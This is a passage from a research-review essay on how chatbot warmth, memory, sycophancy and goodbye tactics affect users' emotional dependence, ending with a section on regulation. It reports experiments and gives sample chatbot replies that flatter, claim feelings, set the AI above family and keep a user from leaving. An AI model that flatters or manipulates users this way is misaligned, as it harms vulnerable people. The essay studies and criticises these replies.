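In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They did this by adding a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes replies in one direction, to the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and talked about themselves. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks.

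On 100-point scales, people who used the warmer versions of the chatbot were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended than people who used the colder ones. They also relied on it 2.7 points more and were 5.8 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. They did not find it more helpful, and they showed no detectable improvement in their emotional health or social lives.

These effects were small on average but varied between people. Some people liked the chatbot less over the month but became sadder about parting from it, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. The difference was one in 11 between people who had a warm version and talked about personal matters and people who had a cold one and talked about politics.

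People grew most attached to the moderately warm version of the model, while the warmest put some people off. On the researchers' scale, where 0 is the model's normal behaviour and 1 is the warmest version, attachment peaked at about 0.5. The median 2025 model they tested scored 0.28, so an ordinary chatbot may already be close to the level of warmth that people find hardest to give up.

A strong persona is also something users can lose when the company changes the chatbot. The people Lee and colleagues studied found changes to the platform more disruptive than pressure from friends, online communities or public opinion. A chatbot that had always presented itself as a program would have less personality to lose in an update.

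### Memory and the number of sessions

A chatbot's memory seems to matter little for attachment. Kirk and colleagues gave half their participants a chatbot that could draw on earlier chats. Those participants noticed and saw the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, but the memory had almost no effect on how attached they became.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind reached a similar result with 992 people who asked for relationship advice every day for five days. They compared a chatbot that had a memory of previous days, one that had a summary of a long questionnaire, and one that had no information about the user. People felt closer to all three as the week went on, and memory did not speed this up. But memory seemed to lead people to disclose more, as the number of personal details in their messages rose faster with the chatbot that had it. For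 Ruth, the stored record may therefore be a greater danger than the attachment.

In the same experiment, participants were less comfortable after five days asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice if their chatbot had a memory or knew nothing about them, but not if it worked from the questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot reciting questionnaire answers seems obviously mechanical and so is harder to treat as a friend, but this is a guess. The difference was clear for experts and only marginal for friends, and the study had no group without a chatbot.

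The number of sessions may matter more. In a second trial, Kirk and colleagues had 1,506 people each talk to one of the five versions once. A month later, warmth had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the growing closeness in the DeepMind study.

One session can help. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a chatbot that challenged people's beliefs about a relationship that had ended. A week after the session, participants who used it were less distressed than those who had only filled in questionnaires, and some of the advantage appeared to remain after a month. Ruth has lost more than someone going through a breakup, and she would probably need more than one conversation. But a service could plan three or four,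 each on its own topic, and then ask whether she needs more.

A chatbot can set limits without cutting the user off. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested small obstacles meant to return people's attention to their own reasoning, and dropped several ideas that merely got in the way. A chatbot could similarly ask Ruth what she makes of the teacher's accounts before it gives its own view. A timer that cut her off at midnight would not improve her judgement, and on a bad night it might send her to the housemates for comfort.

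### Disagreement and goodbyes

A chatbot that always agrees can make people enjoy time with others slightly less. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Some participants discussed personal matters with a chatbot that either affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the rest had no chatbot. People with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though they spent just as much time with others.

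The reason seems to be that people compare the AI with the humans in their lives. Those who used the neutral chatbot felt clearly better understood by the humans than by the AI, but with the agreeable chatbot the gap almost disappeared. In a separate experiment, a single agreeable conversation led people to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them, and left them feeling that they had already talked the problem through. After a conversation like that, Ruth could easily not ring her sister.

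All the chatbots had the same instructions on tone, so the harm probably came from agreement rather than friendliness. Observational evidence supports this. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), researchers asked young adults about 15 aspects of chatbot design, and only validation clearly separated those who felt dependent from those who did not. One such result in 15 comparisons could be chance, but this one is consistent with an experiment.

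Companies can't rely on customers to solve this problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. They mostly liked how easy it was to talk to and how well it seemed to understand them.

The experiments on goodbyes in companion apps showed that guilt and curiosity keep people talking after they have tried to leave. But a cold chatbot can leave people feeling worse. After a month with a chatbot, 44% of Kirk and colleagues' participants chose to say goodbye to it when given the option. Among those who did, 15.8% of people with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% of people with the other versions. The safest design seems to be a short, friendly goodbye with no requests.

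### Other people, other services and the record

Talking to a chatbot about personal matters can make people prefer it to other people, even if they didn't choose it. In the four-week trial with OpenAI, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) found that preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. In two shorter experiments, they asked people whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. Those who had wanted a person but got an AI did not rate it as better than a human listener, yet they became more willing to choose AI next time.

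Ruth might start using a chatbot at two in the morning because nobody else is awake, and a month later turn to it first even during the day, when she could talk to other people. A chatbot could counter this by helping her write to her sister. It is reasonable to hope this would work, but none of these trials compared a chatbot that encouraged such contact with one that did not.

A handover passes the user from the chatbot to a named human service or person. Chatbots differ greatly in whether they offer one. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission that advises Virginia's legislature, describes a test of 25 chatbots in which researchers posed as teenagers in a crisis. General-purpose chatbots named a specific source of help 73.3% of the time, and companion chatbots 11.1%. The test did not track what happened after a referral, so it provides little evidence about what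 a good handover achieves.

Access to transcripts is partly a question of whether users are told honestly who can read their chats. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) points out that people have to treat a chatbot as a confidant to get emotional support from it, while the company may use what they write as training data unless they opt out. Aldous at least told its users that administrators could read everything. Ruth, whose housemates might pick up her phone, also needs a quick way to delete a chat.

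### What should count as success?

Companies have strong incentives to pursue what they can easily measure, such as time spent, messages sent and return visits, according to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026). A month in which Ruth wrote to the chatbot every night and saw nobody would count as her best by those measures.

Low use is not a good target. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) lists several things that researchers should not mistake for dependency, including affection for a chatbot, very long conversations, and extended emotional processing by someone who still has other support. On this view, researchers should judge dependency by whether the person has other support and can cope without the chatbot.

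A service could therefore ask Ruth each month whether she has talked to someone outside the house and whether she has made a decision without consulting the chatbot. This kind of independence can be measured. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had gone two weeks without AI reported feeling more competent and more in charge of their own lives than the comparison group, but only at a follow-up two weeks after the ban. Both differences were about a fifth of a standard deviation.

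Some users should also be able to stop using the chatbot for good. When Zhang and colleagues followed up with Character.AI users after a year, about a quarter of those they reached no longer used chatbots at all. A service for people leaving controlling groups might count some of them as successes, even though a company would count them as lost customers.

### Scoring the replies

Developers can't run a month-long trial each time they change a model, so researchers have built benchmarks, standard sets of test messages with a scoring system. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) developed one, *INTIMA*, from Reddit posts about AI companions. They sent its 368 messages to four models and had a fifth model label each reply for signs that it encouraged attachment or set a boundary. All four encouraged attachment more often than they set boundaries. Kaffee and colleagues also report that boundaries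 became rarer as users seemed more vulnerable. The least common kind of encouragement was presenting the AI as better than other people.

Newer models have replaced those four, and newer benchmarks test whole conversations. *CoMPASS* (2026) scores each of seven signals from 0 to 3, including whether the model brings up emotional matters unprompted, for instance by showing distress at the end of a session. In a pilot, sympathy was hard to tell apart from encouragement of dependence, so a reply now scores 2 or 3 only if it specifically encourages dependence.

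In the largest of these benchmarks, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten leading models. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. The tests went far beyond companionship, ranging from privacy to physical health, and the simulated users put pressure on the models, so the results do not mean that nearly half of ordinary conversations do harm. They do suggest that developers have found it easier to add good behaviour than to remove bad behaviour.

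*CompanionBench* (2026) compared 28 models as emotional companions, and the most common failure was warmth in place of substance. Models made for role play ranked near the bottom. They stayed in character very well, which many of their users want, but that did little to help someone with a problem.

Like Elevate, all these benchmarks score text rather than its effect on people, and nobody has yet shown that a better score leads to less dependence. They are most useful for catching plainly bad replies.

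### "You're the only one who truly understands me"

One message in *INTIMA* contains these words, and Ruth might well write something similar from the café's stockroom. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad to be "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". If Ruth added that her sister thinks she is brainwashed and that her housemates report what she says, the following reply would deepen her reliance.

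| Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|
| "I'm so glad you told me, because I really do understand you." | Claims an understanding that the chatbot can't show it has, and rewards her for saying so. |
| "Your sister judges you and your housemates inform on you, but I never would." | Sets the chatbot above everyone she knows. It also makes a promise about privacy that the company may not keep. |
| "You were right to stop trusting them." | Agrees with a decision about her sister on the strength of one message. |
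| "I'm here for you any time, day or night." | Makes the chatbot the easiest place to turn, without mentioning any other. |
| "Before you go, what did she say that hurt you most?" | Keeps her in the conversation and sends her back over an old injury. |

None of these sentences is cruel, and Ruth would probably feel better after reading them. A more helpful reply might go like this.

| Sentence | What it does |
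|---|---|
| "It must be lonely to watch what you say at home." | Responds to her situation without claiming to share the feeling. |
| "I'm a program and I only know what you type, so I can get things wrong." | Gives her a reason to seek other opinions, including about what the chatbot tells her. |
| "You mentioned that your sister still texts you on Sundays." | Uses memory to bring back a person outside the house. |
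| "If it's safe, would you like help writing her two lines that don't mention the group?" | Offers a small step, checks for danger and leaves the decision to her. |
| "There is also a helpline run by former members, and I can tell you what happens when you ring." | Begins a handover and makes the call less frightening. A real reply would give the name and number. |
| "You can stop here, and delete this chat if anyone else uses your phone." | Makes leaving easy and protects her from her housemates. |

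The second reply does not argue about the teacher, because Ruth has not asked about that. It contains only one question, since people who used the breakup chatbot often complained about long replies and several questions at once.

A chatbot needs to find out who is safe before it suggests that a user turn to anyone for support. In the *INTIMA* example, Claude Sonnet urged the user to "nurture the human connections in your life", and OpenAI's o3-mini told them that they deserved support "from those around you". Kaffee and colleagues count this as setting a boundary, and it is good advice for most lonely people. But the people around Ruth are the ones who hear her confessions. A chatbot that sends her to them with her doubts would help the group control her, and could still earn a good score.

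### How warm should it be?

A frightened person may not stay long enough to hear any evidence. The debunking experiments can't rule this out, because researchers paid participants to finish the conversation. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only about four points more by the twentieth. So warmth helps most at the beginning, when Ruth is deciding whether to keep talking, and attachment builds up later.

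Suppose 100 members try a service, and 60 continue if it is warm but only 45 if it is plain. If one in five of those who continue contacts an outsider, the warm service leads to 12 such contacts and the plain one to nine. At one extra case for every 23 people, two or three of the 60 would also develop early signs of dependency. I would choose the warm service on those figures, because a call to a sister could change someone's life and the signs of dependency were fairly mild. If warmth kept only 50 people, it would gain one contact but add about two such cases, and the choice would be much harder. Apart from the one in 23, I invented these numbers, and nobody has measured them in people who are afraid.

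Developers may be able to keep the helpful parts of "warmth" without the harmful ones, because it covers several things that they can separate. One is constant agreement, which probably caused the harm in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Kirk and colleagues' warm versions combined friendliness with invented feelings and life stories, so their trial can't show whether kindness alone causes attachment. Shi and colleagues found that people expected a human to be more judgemental than an AI, and that this expectation was one of the two strongest predictors of which they chose. A frightened person may mostly need patience and a lack of scolding, which a chatbot can offer without saying that it loves her.

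### What the law requires

American states have moved fastest to regulate companion chatbots. New York passed the first law specifically about them in 2025, requiring operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. California followed with SB 243, which also requires operators to tell minors that the chatbot is not human and to remind them every three hours to take a break. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, according to JCOTS. Most proposals require disclosure and a crisis procedure, and forbid chatbots to pose as licensed professionals. Many also limit manipulative design for minors. Congress had passed no chatbot law by August, though the House had approved a bill with similar protections for children.

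The European Union's AI Act is more general. Companies must make sure people know that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or a difficult social situation, but only if significant harm is likely. The ban probably doesn't cover a chatbot that delays someone by a minute by pleading with them not to go, but it might cover one that persuades someone who has recently left a group not to see her family, if the harm could be proved.

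Chinese regulators proposed the most detailed rules. A December 2025 draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China would require companies to remind users after two hours of continuous use, provide an easy way to exit, and have a human take over when a user threatens suicide. Companies would also have to watch for emotional dependence and could not make replacing social contact a design goal. A Virginia Senate bill contained a similar duty to identify dependence. This duty conflicts with privacy, because a company can only notice that a user is becoming dependent by analysing what the user writes.

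There is little evidence that any of this works. JCOTS supports legislation but describes the options as "untested policy solutions". Disclosure has been tested most directly, with discouraging results. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 98% of people who saw no label still knew that they had talked to an AI, so few people could have learned this from a label. Knowing it does not prevent attachment either, as Kirk and colleagues' participants showed. Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do had more effect than telling them that it is an AI, which is all that most state laws require.

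A break reminder after three hours would never reach a typical Character.AI user, because Claypool put average daily use at no more than 93 minutes. A rule against obstructing users who try to end a chat looks more promising, because experiments have shown that manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people in the conversation. JCOTS recommends such a rule for all users, along with a default model that flatters less. However, the experiments don't show that banning this tactic would stop companies from finding another.

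Crisis procedures may save lives, but Ruth would trigger one only if she mentioned suicide or self-harm. She could spend a year telling a chatbot that it alone understands her without using any of the words the software looks for. Virginia's Senate bill also would not have covered a chatbot that her teacher set up for the students in the house, because the bill applied only to operators with at least 500,000 monthly users.
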